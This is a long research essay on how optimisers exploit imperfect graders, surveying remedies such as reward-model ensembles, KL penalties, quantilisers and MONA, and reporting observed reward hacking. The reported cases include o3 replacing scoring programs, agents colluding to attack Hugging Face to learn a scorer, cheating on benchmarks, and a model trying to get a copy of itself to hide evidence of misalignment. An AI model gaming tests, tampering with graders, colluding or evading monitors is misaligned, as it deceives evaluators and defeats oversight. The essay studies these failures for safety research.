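Adversarial training is harder to apply to text than to photographs. A slightly altered picture of a dog still shows a dog, so designers know the correct label. With text, however, when an attacker writes a strange answer that gets a high score, somebody has to decide whether it is actually bad.

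Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, used a second reward model to decide. They trained a language model by reinforcement learning to write answers with the highest possible value of

R₁ − λR₂,

where R₁ is the score from the reward model under attack, R₂ is the score from the other reward model, and λ was between 8 and 12. The answers also had to score above the average for ordinary answers on the model under attack. If one reward model gives an answer a high score and the other gives it a very low one, the answer is probably bad.

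The attack worked on three leading reward models, with 27 billion, 70 billion and 340 billion parameters. Human judges agreed that the attacker's answer was worse than the ordinary one in 100%, 83% and 79% of comparisons, respectively. The 27-billion model gave high scores to answers that only repeated the prompt, the 70-billion model to long answers with gibberish in the middle, and the 340-billion model to answers without punctuation. For the 70-billion model, one language-model judge rated the attacker's answer as worse in only 24% of its comparisons, so designers who relied on that judge would have greatly underestimated the problem.

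Bukharin and colleagues hardened a reward model by adding about 1,000 pairs to its training data, each with an ordinary answer marked as better and an attacker's answer marked as worse. They retrained the model from scratch and attacked it again. After two rounds, the attack no longer worked. A language model trained against the hardened grader kept improving for two to three times as many steps as one trained against an ordinary grader. The hardened grader was also slightly more accurate on a standard test, whereas image classifiers usually lose accuracy when trained to be robust. The main drawback was that computation tripled, from 224 to 672 GPU-hours.

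The remedy mostly delayed the decline in quality. In the experiment with a gold reward model, the best quality reached in training rose only a little. Using more than about 1,000 attack examples made the results worse, and Bukharin and colleagues think this was because the examples were too similar.

The attack's failure after two rounds of training is also little evidence that other attacks would fail. KataGo had nine rounds of such training, and new opponents still beat it. This attack searches for answers on which two reward models disagree, so it misses any error that both make. It is also limited to ordinary language. The attack that Zhang and colleagues used to find high-scoring gibberish had neither limit. Their attacker wrote normal text, but a fixed table replaced each piece of it with another before it reached the grader, and the attacker learned only from the grader's score. They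 did not try this on a grader hardened by Bukharin and colleagues' method, so these results don't show whether such a grader would resist it.

### Fresh human labels

Designers can also keep retraining the grader on human labels of the actor's latest outputs. In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) tried collecting all the human comparisons at the start of training. An agent playing the video game Pong then sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, and it repeated the same rally endlessly. When comparisons were collected throughout training, people could correct such behaviour once it appeared.

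This remedy takes human time instead of computing time, and it can fix only the errors that people notice. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, training the model made people more likely to accept its wrong answers. New labels from the same people, under the same time limits, would have trained the grader to accept those answers too.

### Several graders at once

An ensemble is a group of graders whose scores the designers combine. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained five reward models on the same data with different random seeds. They tried combining the scores by taking the lowest, and by taking the average and subtracting a penalty that grows with disagreement among the models. With the lowest score, an actor gains from an error only if all five graders make it.

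Coste and colleagues used Gao and colleagues' design, with a larger reward model as the gold standard. In searches through up to 12,500 answers per question, both methods prevented the fall in gold score. The final gold score was up to about 30% higher than with a single grader, and up to about 75% higher when a quarter of the training labels were wrong. Reinforcement learning still exploited the ensembles somewhat, until they added a small penalty for moving away from the base distribution.

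Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, were less optimistic. For each of three tasks, at each of three model sizes, they built 25 reward models from five separately pretrained networks. The 25 were almost equally accurate on ordinary test data. But on two of the tasks, when two reward models with different pretraining each picked the best of 16 answers, they chose different ones more than half the time. So designers can't tell from a test on ordinary data which grader will hold up under a search.

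Ensembles of five graders did better than single graders, and ensembles whose members were pretrained separately did better than those whose members shared their pretraining. Some exploitation still got through every ensemble because all the members made the same mistakes. For example, language models trained to write accurate summaries made them too short, those trained to write good summaries made them too long, and assistants overused stock formats.

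The two studies are compatible because their training data differed. Eisenstein and colleagues trained most of their graders on human preferences, and any bias in those preferences reaches every member of the ensemble. Coste and colleagues used labels from another reward model, with random noise. An ensemble averages out errors that arise by chance in training, but it can't remove errors that come from the data. One of Turner's readers suggested using a large, diverse ensemble of plan graders but suspected that a superintelligence would still find a way around it. Eisenstein and colleagues' result partly supports that suspicion, since a capable actor would have reason to look for the shared errors.

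Running five graders takes more compute than running one, and pretraining five networks takes far more. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) reduced the compute needed by giving one network three separate final layers, which performed about as well as three full reward models. According to *UMM-RM* (2025), another comparison found that members with their own small sets of extra parameters resisted exploitation better than members that differed only in the final layer. More recent designs send each answer to specialised parts of a single network, which usually makes grading slower. Members that share more of a network probably share more of its errors, so the ensembles that need the least compute may give the least protection against an intensive search.

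### Provers and verifiers trained together

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, trained the actor to be easier to grade. They alternated between training a small verifier to predict whether solutions to school mathematics problems were correct and training a larger model to write the solutions. They rewarded the larger model for solutions that the verifier accepted, which had to be correct in its "helpful" role and wrong in its "sneaky" role.

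Over the rounds, the helpful solutions became more accurate and the verifier became harder to fool. People with limited time also got better at checking the helpful solutions, although no human took part in the training. This is encouraging because a designer might use a small model to teach an actor to write long plans that people can check.

But people got worse at checking the sneaky solutions, so the training had also produced a model that was better at misleading human graders. A designer who deploys the helpful model needs to be sure that it is not playing the sneaky role. The method also requires a way to tell which solutions are correct. Bukharin and colleagues point out that it works only for tasks such as school mathematics, where a rule can check the answer, so it does not apply directly to plans.

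Training the actor to produce solutions that are both correct and easy for a small verifier to follow reduces its capability. Kirchner and colleagues found that training for correct answers alone can make solutions harder to follow, so a designer who imposes both requirements may have to give up some correct solutions that are hard to explain.

### Debates before weaker judges

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, tested debate with judges who could be misled, which the debate theorems leave out. Two language models argued for different answers to a question about a story. The judge could not read the story, but the debaters could quote from it. Language-model judges chose the right answer 76% of the time and people 88%, compared with 48% and 60% when they had neither the story nor a debate. Optimising the debaters to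 be more persuasive made the judges more accurate, whereas Turner expects the opposite from optimising against a single grader. Persuasiveness apparently helped the honest side more when an opponent was present.

The judges in this experiment lacked information that an honest debater could supply with a quotation, but a grader of plans may have the entire plan and still miss the flaw. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel et al., 2024) included tasks of this kind, where the judge had the same information as the debaters but was a weaker model. Debate did better than a single adviser who argued for a randomly assigned answer. But it was reliably better than letting the judge answer alone only when the debaters had information that the judge lacked.

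A debate takes at least twice as much computation as a single answer, and it also takes up the judge's time. The judge may also reject correct answers, since people in Khan and colleagues' experiment still chose the wrong side 12% of the time. An actor that submits many plans could benefit from an error rate like that, as attackers did when they made thousands of attempts against a language-model judge.

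### A penalty for straying

Developers who train a language model against a reward model usually penalise it for moving away from the model they started with. Write π₀ for the base distribution, π for the distribution after training, and r(x) for the grade of an output x. Training then tries to maximise

E_π[r(x)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀),

where β sets the strength of the penalty. The exact solution is

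π*(x) = π₀(x) · exp(r(x)/β) / Z,

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. With a little algebra, the objective becomes β log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*). A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are the same, so the objective is highest when π equals π*.

The formula shows how much protection the penalty gives. Suppose 10% of the plans in the base distribution are good and score 10, nearly all the others are mediocre and score 5, and one plan in a billion is a disaster that the grader scores at 40. After ideal training, the system chooses as follows:

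| Strength of penalty | Good plan | Mediocre plan | Disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| β = 1 | 0.001% | 0.0001% | 99.999% |
| β = 2 | 56% | 42% | 1.8% |
| β = 4 | 28% | 72% | 0.0005% |

The strong penalty makes the disaster very unlikely, but it makes the system choose mediocre plans most of the time. The weak penalty fails completely because the probability of a plan grows exponentially with its score. If the disaster's score were 80 instead of 40, the system would choose it about 10% of the time even with β = 4. Kwa and colleagues' theorem about heavy-tailed errors is a general version of this result.

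By capping the scores, designers can guarantee a limit on how much more likely any plan becomes. If all scores lie between 0 and 10, no plan becomes more than exp(10/β) times as likely as before, which is about 150 times for β = 2. Without a cap, designers have to guess how large the grader's errors can be.

In Coste and colleagues' experiments, a penalty could stop a single reward model's score from diverging from the gold score, but it had to be 20 times as strong as the penalty they combined with an ensemble. At that strength, it considerably reduced the final quality. Eisenstein and colleagues explain that a penalty does not correct the reward model's errors, and that it discourages the model being trained from moving towards better answers as much as towards overrated ones.

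### Quantilisers

Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a limit that doesn't depend on the size of the scores. A q-quantiliser ranks the plans in a base distribution by score and picks one at random from the top fraction q (the top 10% if q = 0.1), weighting each plan by its base probability. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) suggests a base distribution that weights each action by how likely a person is to take it.

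A q-quantiliser never makes a plan more than 1/q times as likely as it was in the base distribution D. If C(p) is the harm that plan p does, and is never negative, the expected harm is therefore

Σ Q(p)C(p) ≤ (1/q) · Σ D(p)C(p).

So if a plan drawn from the base distribution causes a certain harm one time in a million, a quantiliser with q = 0.001 causes it at most one time in a thousand. This limit holds however badly the grader misjudges the harmful plans. In the example with the one-in-a-billion disaster, a quantiliser with q = 0.1 would choose a good plan almost every time and the disaster once in 100 million choices.

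Best-of-n sampling has a similar guarantee. It can choose only from the n plans it draws, so no plan is more than n times as likely to be chosen as it would be in a single draw.

Taylor also proved that if designers know only that the base distribution's expected harm is below some limit, no other method with the same guarantee about harm can get a higher expected score than quantilising. A commenter in *Explained simply quantilizers* considers this theorem the important part of her work, since keeping an AI close to a safe policy is a common idea that reward-model training already uses.

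*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) considers what happens to the quantiliser's guarantee when graders can underrate plans as well as overrate them. The base distribution may then have a low average harm only because large hidden benefits cancel large hidden harms, and picking the top scorers might keep the harms and lose the benefits. If the hidden benefits have no upper limit, a quantiliser has no guarantee, and only plain imitation of the base distribution does.

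Carey also tested quantilisers on three games with flawed scores. In one, a simulated hopping robot was scored on how far it leaned forward, so an ordinary learner leaned over and fell. He approximated each quantiliser by training a network to imitate the highest-scoring human demonstrations. In all three games, the quantilisers did better by the true measure than an agent that maximised the flawed score. But a network that imitated all the demonstrations did somewhat better than the quantilisers in two games. A quantiliser clearly beat that network only in the hopping game, with q = 0.01. The hopping game did not meet the condition for Taylor's guarantee, while the pinball game did, so the results don't follow the theory closely. This may be because Carey's networks only approximated true quantilisers.

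### Choosing q

A smaller q gives the grader more influence, but whether this helps depends on how the grader's errors are distributed. In the setup of the earlier examples, where true values and errors are independent, lowering q from 0.1 to 0.001 with normal errors raises the chosen plan's average true value from about 1.2 to 2.4. With the heavy-tailed errors, the same change lowers it from about 0.9 to 0.3. Designers who don't know which kind of error they face can't tell which q is better, although they know how much extra harm each q could allow.

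Ambitious tasks require a small q. If only one human plan in a billion would cure a disease, a quantiliser needs a q of about a billionth to choose one reliably, and it could then make a harmful plan a billion times as likely as it was among human plans. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), which sets out Google DeepMind's research plans, says that weaker optimisation probably won't add enough safety to justify the lost performance, and that a uniform limit on planning has a "significant performance cost".

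Another difficulty is that the bound on harm weakens over long tasks if the agent quantilises each step separately. Suppose it has ten equally likely actions at each of 50 steps, and q = 0.1. The top 10% of ten actions is a single action, so the agent always takes the highest-scoring one, as a maximiser would, and the bound grows to 10⁵⁰ times the base rate. Quantilising whole plans keeps the bound at ten times the base rate, but the designers then need a base distribution over whole plans. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends quantilisation to sequences of decisions and gives a polynomial-time algorithm, so computing such a policy is not fundamentally harder than ordinary optimisation.

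### Which base distribution?

Turner asks what base distribution and what q the designers would use. He doubts that any q would select mostly diamond-making plans if the base distribution gave every plan the same probability.

The earlier count of tricks shows when he is right. The shorter trick fixes 15 of the 50 steps, so one plan in 10¹⁵ contains it. If honest diamond-making fixes only ten steps, one plan in 10¹⁰ makes diamonds honestly, and a quantiliser with q = 10⁻¹⁰ picks a plan with the trick at most once in 100,000 attempts. If honest diamond-making fixes 20 steps, plans with the trick outnumber honest plans by 100,000 to one, and no choice of q helps when both kinds get the top score.

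His objection to satisficing, which means accepting any plan above a passing score, rests on the same count. A quantiliser can become a satisficer if many plans reach the grader's maximum score. When plans tie at the cut-off, the definition in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) divides the remaining probability among them in proportion to their base probabilities. If more than a fraction q of all plans get the top score, the quantiliser draws from the base distribution restricted to those plans, so the chosen plan's safety depends on that distribution.

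A distribution of human plans is much safer than a uniform one. In MIRI's example, an agent could satisfy its goal by building a second AI that maximises the score. People hardly ever do this, so a quantiliser based on human behaviour probably wouldn't either. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the method to picking an apple at random from a large heap with one rotten apple in it, which is safe even if nobody knows which apple is rotten. But it also raises the question of where a trusted distribution would come from. A language model trained on human writing is an obvious candidate, but it would need to be accurate about very rare plans, for which it has the least data. The quantiliser would also almost never choose plans that no person would write, including some of the plans that designers want a capable AI for.

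One of Turner's readers worried that an AI that doesn't maximise would lose to a competitor's AI that does. Turner replied that maximising over all plans wastes effort, because the agent has to defend its grader against the plans its search finds. This is a fair point about searching every plan, but an AI with a smaller q would still often beat one with a larger q on tasks the grader judges well.

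### Sampling and maximising

Turner's readers also disagreed about whether drawing a plan from a model differs from searching for a high score. One of them compared human planning to an image generator guided by a classifier. The generator supplies plausible plans, and the classifier steers it towards plans that seem likely to work. A planner that ignored plausibility and maximised the classifier's score would get nonsense.

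Another reader answered that sampling from a conditioned model is basically the same as maximising a score minus a penalty for departing from the model, as in the formula for π*. If so, Turner's arguments against maximisers might apply to sampling too.

A third reader gave a counterexample in which someone wants a 600-token essay praising a company. Sampling from a language model will usually produce a reasonable essay, but searching for the 600 tokens with the highest score may produce the word "good" 600 times. The readers traced the disagreement to what the formula maximises. It selects the best distribution over essays and applies the penalty to the distribution as a whole, so its result differs from that of a search for the single best essay.

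Conditioning a model on an event with probability q makes each plan at most 1/q times as likely as it was before, the same bound as a quantiliser's. If the event is "the grader gives this plan at least 9 out of 10" and one plan in 100 gets that score, a harmful plan becomes at most 100 times as likely. If only one plan in 10²⁰ meets the condition, the bound is useless, and most of the plans that meet it may fool the grader. Sampling is therefore much safer than maximising when the condition is modest, but the advantage shrinks as the condition becomes more demanding.

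### Low scores for unfamiliar designs

Designers can lower the scores of plans unlike any in their data instead of limiting the search. *Conservative Objective Models for Effective Offline Model-Based Optimization* (Trabucco et al., 2021) does this for problems such as designing an object from a fixed set of past measurements. During training, its method searches for designs that the learned grader scores highly, then lowers those scores while keeping the scores of measured designs close to their real values. A later search is then less likely to leave the region that the data cover.

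This is adversarial training in which no one checks whether the high-scoring designs are bad. It needs no second grader or new labels, but it also lowers the scores of unfamiliar designs that are good. In the terms of the first section, it gives up on a grader that is accurate everywhere, sense (a), to get closer to one whose high scores designers can trust, sense (b). The method also tries to prevent overestimates only near the training data, and an actor that can submit any plan could search further away.

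### Approval one step at a time

An agent that learns from the eventual outcome can learn to set up an exploit several steps ahead. For example, a language model might write tests for a program, then write the program and receive a reward if it passes. The model can earn more reward by writing tests that are easy to pass.

In *MONA* (2025), Farquhar and colleagues propose a way to remove this incentive. Each step earns only an immediate reward plus an approval score, which is an overseer's estimate of how much the step improves the prospects for the rest of the task. Later outcomes never change the reward for an earlier step. Easy tests therefore earn nothing extra when the program passes, and an overseer who sees that the tests are poor will give them a low score. This prevented the exploit in the paper's test-writing experiment.

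The agent can still look ahead, but only as far as the overseer's approval guides it. If a strategy works for reasons the overseer can't foresee, the agent never learns it, whether it is an exploit or a brilliant idea. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* still favours this limit over weaker optimisation in general, because it preserves short-term performance.

*MONA* describes the result as exchanging exploits that take many steps for exploits that take one, and says the latter are easier to deal with. Judging one small action at a time is easier than judging the outcome of a long project, but this benefit depends on the steps being small. Turner's actor submits a complete plan as a single step, so the overseer who approves it is again a grader facing a search through every plan the actor can write.

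## Observed exploitation of graders in frontier training and testing

Researchers designed most of the experiments so far to study how graders fail. Evaluators and developers have also caught the most capable models exploiting graders in ordinary training and testing. Most of these graders are programs that score code, so they are simpler than a grader of real-world plans.

### Cheating on coding tasks

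METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do, describes in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) how OpenAI's o3 model behaved on programming and AI research tasks. One task was to write a fast routine for a graphics chip, and a scoring program compared the routine's output with a correct answer it had already computed. o3 wrote code that found the stored answer and returned it. The code also disabled a step that the timing depended on, so the routine seemed to take almost no time. On another task, o3 replaced the scoring program with one that always reported a perfect score.

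Replacing the scoring program is tampering, which Turner's argument doesn't cover. METR counts tampering and exploitation together as "reward hacking", so its rates don't show how often a working grader misjudged what o3 submitted.

METR found reward hacking in 0.7% of o3's runs on HCAST, a large set of software tasks. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, the rate was about 30%, and on one of those tasks o3 did it at some point in every run. METR suggests that the rate may be higher because o3 could read the whole scoring function on RE-Bench, though those tasks may also be harder. If access to the code is the reason, the result supports the earlier point that robustness in sense (c) depends on what the optimiser can see.

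On many tasks, o3 could recognise that it was cheating. METR asked it ten times whether its plan for the graphics chip followed the user's intention, and it answered no every time. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, reprints METR's results from one task, which o3 ran 20 times under each set of instructions. o3 planned to cheat in 80% of runs with the original instructions, 80% when told not to cheat, and 95% when told to use only methods the designer probably intended. The difference between 80% and 95% is three runs and could be chance, but telling o3 not to cheat clearly wasn't enough to stop it.

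o3 earned no reward for its scores in these tests. METR infers that it had learned to cheat in training, on tasks that were presumably similar.

### Rates and what they count

Hamin and Edelman, in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, searched a larger set of records from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which evaluates AI models for the US government. They define cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task is meant to measure and how evaluators implemented it, in a way that "subverts the validity of the measurement". They call it *solution contamination* when a model finds information that reveals the solution, and *grader gaming* when its solution scores well without doing what the evaluators intended.

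| Test | What models did | Kind of cheating | Share of runs, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench (hacking puzzles) | Found answers or walkthroughs online | Solution contamination | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified (real software bugs) | Read a later version of the code | Solution contamination | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Disabled checks or wrote code to suit the tests | Grader gaming | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench, CAISI's version (known security flaws) | Crashed a server without using the intended flaw | Grader gaming | 4.8% |

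The rates behind these averages differ widely between models and tasks. According to CAISI's detailed results, the 0.2% for SWE-bench Verified comes from five solutions by one model, o4-mini, which attempted 498 tasks, giving it a rate of about 1%. The search found no such cases for the other models. The 4.8% comes from only 15 tasks, a few of which had loopholes that several models found.

In solution contamination, the grader may judge the solution correctly. If a model copies a bug fix from a later version of the software, the fix works, and a user who wanted the bug fixed would be happy with it. The score is misleading only as a measure of whether the model could have written the fix itself.

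Failed attempts were much more common than successful ones. On Cybench, every model that CAISI checked for guessing answers tried it, but none of the guesses succeeded. Several models edited the tests on SWE-bench Verified, but this had no effect because the scoring program restores the tests before grading. The low rates are therefore partly due to graders withstanding simple attacks, not only to models refraining from cheating.

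The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found much higher rates in its hacking tests in July 2026, but it counted attempts, so comparing its figures with CAISI's doesn't show that cheating has become more common. All five models it tested tried to cheat, and GPT-5.4 did so 14.1% of the time, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. Cloud Security Alliance's *Every Frontier Model Cheated* (2026) gives 475 runs per model, which would make about 67 runs for GPT-5.4. AISI reviews transcripts by hand and, to the best of its knowledge, its published results contain no undetected cheating.

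### Tasks with no honest solution

Anthropic tests its models on tasks that are impossible to complete as intended, so any apparent success must come from an exploit. This avoids the need for a better grader to check the first one. *Reward Hacking*, a digest of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview (the safety report that accompanies a model), gives these rates:

| Impossible task | Instruction | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Mythos Preview |
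|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | No warning | 45.0% | 37.5% |
| Coding | Told not to exploit the test | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| Using a computer's graphical interface | No warning | 24.0% | 13.3% |
| Using a computer's graphical interface | Told not to exploit the test | 31.6% | 3.8% |

Mythos Preview exploited these tasks less, although it is the more capable model. The rates don't apply to ordinary work, where an honest solution usually exists. This kind of test is also easy to get wrong, and Anthropic (2025) had to correct the impossible-task figures in its system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.

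Rogero finds mixed evidence on whether more capable models exploit graders more often. Two of the studies he cites found that they generally do, but OpenAI's GPT models were an exception in one and Anthropic's Claude models in the other. A third found the opposite. He is more confident that the exploits have become more sophisticated.

### Exploits during training

An exploit that succeeds during training does more damage than one in a test, because training reinforces whatever scores well. Rogero describes a harmless case at OpenAI, which had built a reward model to give its AI a "Nerdy" personality. The reward model happened to give higher scores to answers that mentioned goblins and similar creatures. Models trained on those scores learned to mention these creatures, and the habit spread when OpenAI trained other models on their outputs. Nothing suggests that the models were trying to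 fool the grader.

Other exploits looked more deliberate. When Qwen's developers blocked some commands that gave access to GitHub, where many solutions are public, their agents tried others. Rogero also describes how OpenAI's agents exploited an internal software system for more than two months before a crash in early July 2026 alerted the company. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses and continued training, but days later the agents found another way to use the same system. Arbital's warning about patches predicts this pattern.

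Later that month, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. About 1,200 agents communicated through an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 took part in the attack, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). METR and Redwood Research investigated, and SC Media UK's *1,200 OpenAI agents colluded to cheat evaluations* quotes their finding that the attack "seemed primarily motivated by understanding the implementation of the scorer". Much of the board's discussion was about tricking the scorer into passing challenges that seemed impossible.

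These agents tried to find out how the grader worked, so designers who rely on a guarantee in sense (c) can't treat the optimiser's means as fixed. A capable enough optimiser may acquire the information that the designers assumed it lacked.

### Scoring the cheaters

Evaluators who catch a model cheating still have to decide how to score the run. METR (2026) faced this problem when it measured the 50% time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. This is how long a skilled person takes on tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. Sol had the highest detected rate of cheating of any public model METR had tested with the same software. For example, it hid exploits in intermediate submissions to reveal a task's secret tests.

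| Treatment of runs with cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Suppose a model attempts a long task ten times, succeeding honestly in four runs, failing in three and cheating in three. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 57% if the cheating runs are excluded, and 70% if they count as successes. Only the first figure is below the 50% threshold, so how cheating is scored determines whether the task is within the model's horizon.

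None of the three treatments measures what Sol could do without cheating. A run in which it cheated might have succeeded honestly, so counting it as a failure can underestimate Sol's ability. Leaving such runs out removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks. METR doesn't consider any of the three numbers robust. Instead, it judged from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models.

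### Tests that reject correct work

Graders also make mistakes that no model exploits. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems, chosen because o3 did not solve them consistently in 64 attempts. Experienced engineers found serious flaws in 82 of the 138 (59.4%). In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. For example, one problem's tests required a function called "get_annotation", a name that wasn't in the problem description. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description didn't include.

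A test that rejects correct work can still be robust in sense (b), but in practice the solutions that pass it will tend to come from models that have seen the answer or found an exploit. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve from their descriptions. On one of them, its written reasoning showed that it remembered the required detail from the software's release notes.

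OpenAI recommended another benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, and later withdrew the recommendation. In *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. Human reviewers judged 249 tasks broken, compared with 200 for a process that relied mainly on AI agents. The reviewers also found that the tests for 9.4% of the tasks checked too little, so an incomplete solution could pass. These are the tests that fail sense (b).

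The best score on SWE-bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that passed every sound task and no broken ones would score 70%. The leading model must therefore have passed about a third of the broken tasks or more, through lax tests, knowledge of the original fix or lucky guesses.

### Imperfect graders that still work

The best argument against Turner's pessimism is that developers have trained far more capable models with graders like these. Some of the measured progress is false, but much of it remains when evaluators close the loopholes. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, had an AI auditor review 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 Max on SWE-bench Pro. Rogero reports that 63% of the successful solutions came from looking up a known fix. Hyrax (2026) reports that the model's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0% when Cursor blocked the sources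 of those fixes.

Looked-up fixes accounted for about 55 percentage points of the original score, but the score fell by only 14 points in the sealed test. The model could apparently solve about three quarters of those tasks without looking up the fixes. The sealed test isn't a clean measurement either, since the model's 73% score is higher than the share of tasks OpenAI considers sound. Still, a high rate of cheating doesn't mean that a model lacks the skill being tested. The same is true of Sol, which had a time horizon of about 11 hours even when METR counted every detected cheat as a failure.

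Developers can also repair graders. CVE-Bench's developers released a new version that closes loopholes of the kind CAISI found, and CAISI planned to adopt it. OpenAI points out that AI models now make benchmark flaws easier to find.

These successes support Shah's view that a grader with errors can be good enough. They also fit Gao and colleagues' finding that quality rises before it falls, since a developer who fixes or replaces a grader in time can keep most of the improvement. But the clearest successes are in programming and mathematics, where people can run the code or check the proof afterwards. METR warns that alignment research has less reliable measures of success than research on making AI more capable, so reward hacking could slow progress in automating safety work while capabilities keep advancing.

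### Exploits missing from the counts

All these rates include only the cases that someone detected. METR compared two ways of detecting reward hacking in RE-Bench runs by an older model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Inspecting unusually high scores found three cases and an AI monitor found four, including two of the same cases. If the monitor catches two thirds of all cases, as it did of those found by inspecting scores, there were about six in total and both methods missed one. But an exploit that earned an ordinary score and looked like honest work would probably escape both methods, and the estimate would not include it.

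CAISI has a similar problem on a larger scale. In *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025), three AI reviewers rated their confidence that a run involved cheating, and CAISI reported only cases with an average rating of at least 5 out of 10. People then confirmed each successful case. This removes false alarms but can't recover cases the reviewers overlooked.

A falling rate of detected exploits would be hard to interpret for the same reason. Developers could penalise a model whenever a monitor catches it cheating, but METR warns that this also rewards cheating that the monitor can't detect. METR would prefer that they fix the scoring function. It found Sol's visible misbehaviour reassuring in one respect, because it suggested that OpenAI would also notice more dangerous tendencies. METR says that if future models misbehaved much less, it could become more worried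 that they had learned to evade detection. OpenAI had already told METR of incidents in which Sol tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misalignment.

Today's models are also weaker optimisers than the actor in Turner's argument. In METR's 2025 tests, o3 usually described its exploits openly, and they tended to produce programs that failed in obvious ways. An actor that understood its grader better could leave its exploits undisclosed and choose ones that don't cause obvious failures. The confirmed cases also include only exploits that investigators could eventually work out. Turner is concerned with plans that look good to everyone able to judge them, and an exploit of that kind would be recorded as a success.

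## Whether an agent can pursue a goal without a robust grader

To avoid these failures, Turner proposes a values-executing agent, which would aim at diamonds themselves and so have no reason to exploit a grader. He argues that designers need a robust grader only if their agent aims at high grades.

### Two children

Turner explains the difference with a parable. A mother whose son has been getting into trouble at school wants him to work hard and behave well. She can change what he wants in one of two ways. The first produces *value-child*, who wants to work hard and behave well. The second produces *evaluation-child*, who wants to do whatever his model of his mother would rate as working hard and behaving well.

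At first the two children act alike. Then evaluation-child notices that his mother has a crush on his gym teacher and that she unconsciously rates plans higher if they keep him near the teacher. He works a little less and spends more time around the gym. Once he is much cleverer, he studies how his model of his mother turns plans into ratings, and finds that writing certain symbols on a blackboard with his head tilted at 63 degrees gets a rating of 10 million, while good behaviour gets 8 or 9. Value-child becomes just as clever, but he has no reason to write the symbols, because writing them is not hard work.

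Dai asked how the mother is supposed to produce value-child. Turner suggested giving the boy sweets and praise when he works hard, and explaining why he is getting them. He added that the parable only requires such minds to be possible, and people who care about working hard show that they are.

### Why value-child needs no robust grader

Turner uses "value" to mean an influence on decisions that is active in some situations and not in others. Values in this sense don't have to be perfect. Someone who values sweets may have thousands of small habits, such as looking for sweets when hungry or salivating at the word, and would still value sweets without the salivating habit. Similarly, a pupil who cares slightly more about grades and one who cares slightly more about learning will probably both do well at school.

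Turner next claims that values direct an agent's search for plans and are not the target of that search. On value-child's first day, his friends start talking about a video game. Value-child predicts that the conversation will make him daydream in mathematics class, so he finds an excuse to leave. His wish to work hard determines what he thinks about next, but he never searches for the plan that would make him feel most hard-working.

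Finally, an agent that can think about its own thinking can ask whether searching through every possible plan for the highest score would actually produce diamonds. If it knows that its judgement has flaws and that the search would find them, it will predict that the search would produce few diamonds, and so not run it. Vivek Hebbar, one of Turner's readers, pointed out that an agent's evaluator can in this way give a low score to the plan "do whatever I would score highest".

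This protection depends on how well the agent knows its own weaknesses. KataGo was more than 99% confident of winning while it was losing its ring of stones, and an agent that confident in a mistaken judgement would have no warning. Turner accepts that value-child can be fooled. A reader imagined value-child learning some popular neuroscience and asking a friend to operate on his brain to make him more hardworking, which would kill him. Turner claims only that value-child does not go looking for such mistakes.

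In an agent with several values, one value may still drive a search for plans that mislead another. In an example of Turner's, a person's desire for luxury leads them to consider buying a golden laptop and to focus on how the purchase will stimulate the economy, which appeals to their altruism. Turner expects this to stop once an agent is clever enough to strike a bargain among its values, but he doesn't explain in detail how this would happen.

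### A planning loop

Turner also sketched the planning of a diamond-valuing agent in a few lines of code, which he calls preliminary:

1. Start with the plan of doing nothing, predict its consequences, and score them for diamonds.
2. Ask a learned model for five possible changes to the plan.
3. Predict the consequences of each changed plan, and keep a change if it raises the score.
4. When no change helps, carry out the plan. This may mean running a different kind of search, for instance for better ways to synthesise diamonds.

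(The published code has a slip in the third step. It predicts the consequences of the old plan instead of the changed one, so it would never accept a change.)

The loop contains a grader and keeps any change that scores higher. Its safety depends mostly on which changes the learned model generates. If one change in a thousand gets a huge score it doesn't deserve, an agent that considers 500 changes has about a 40% chance of meeting at least one, and it will probably keep it. If the rate is only one in 10²⁰, the agent will almost certainly never meet one. Turner's count of all possible plans doesn't settle which case applies, because the model doesn't generate plans at random.

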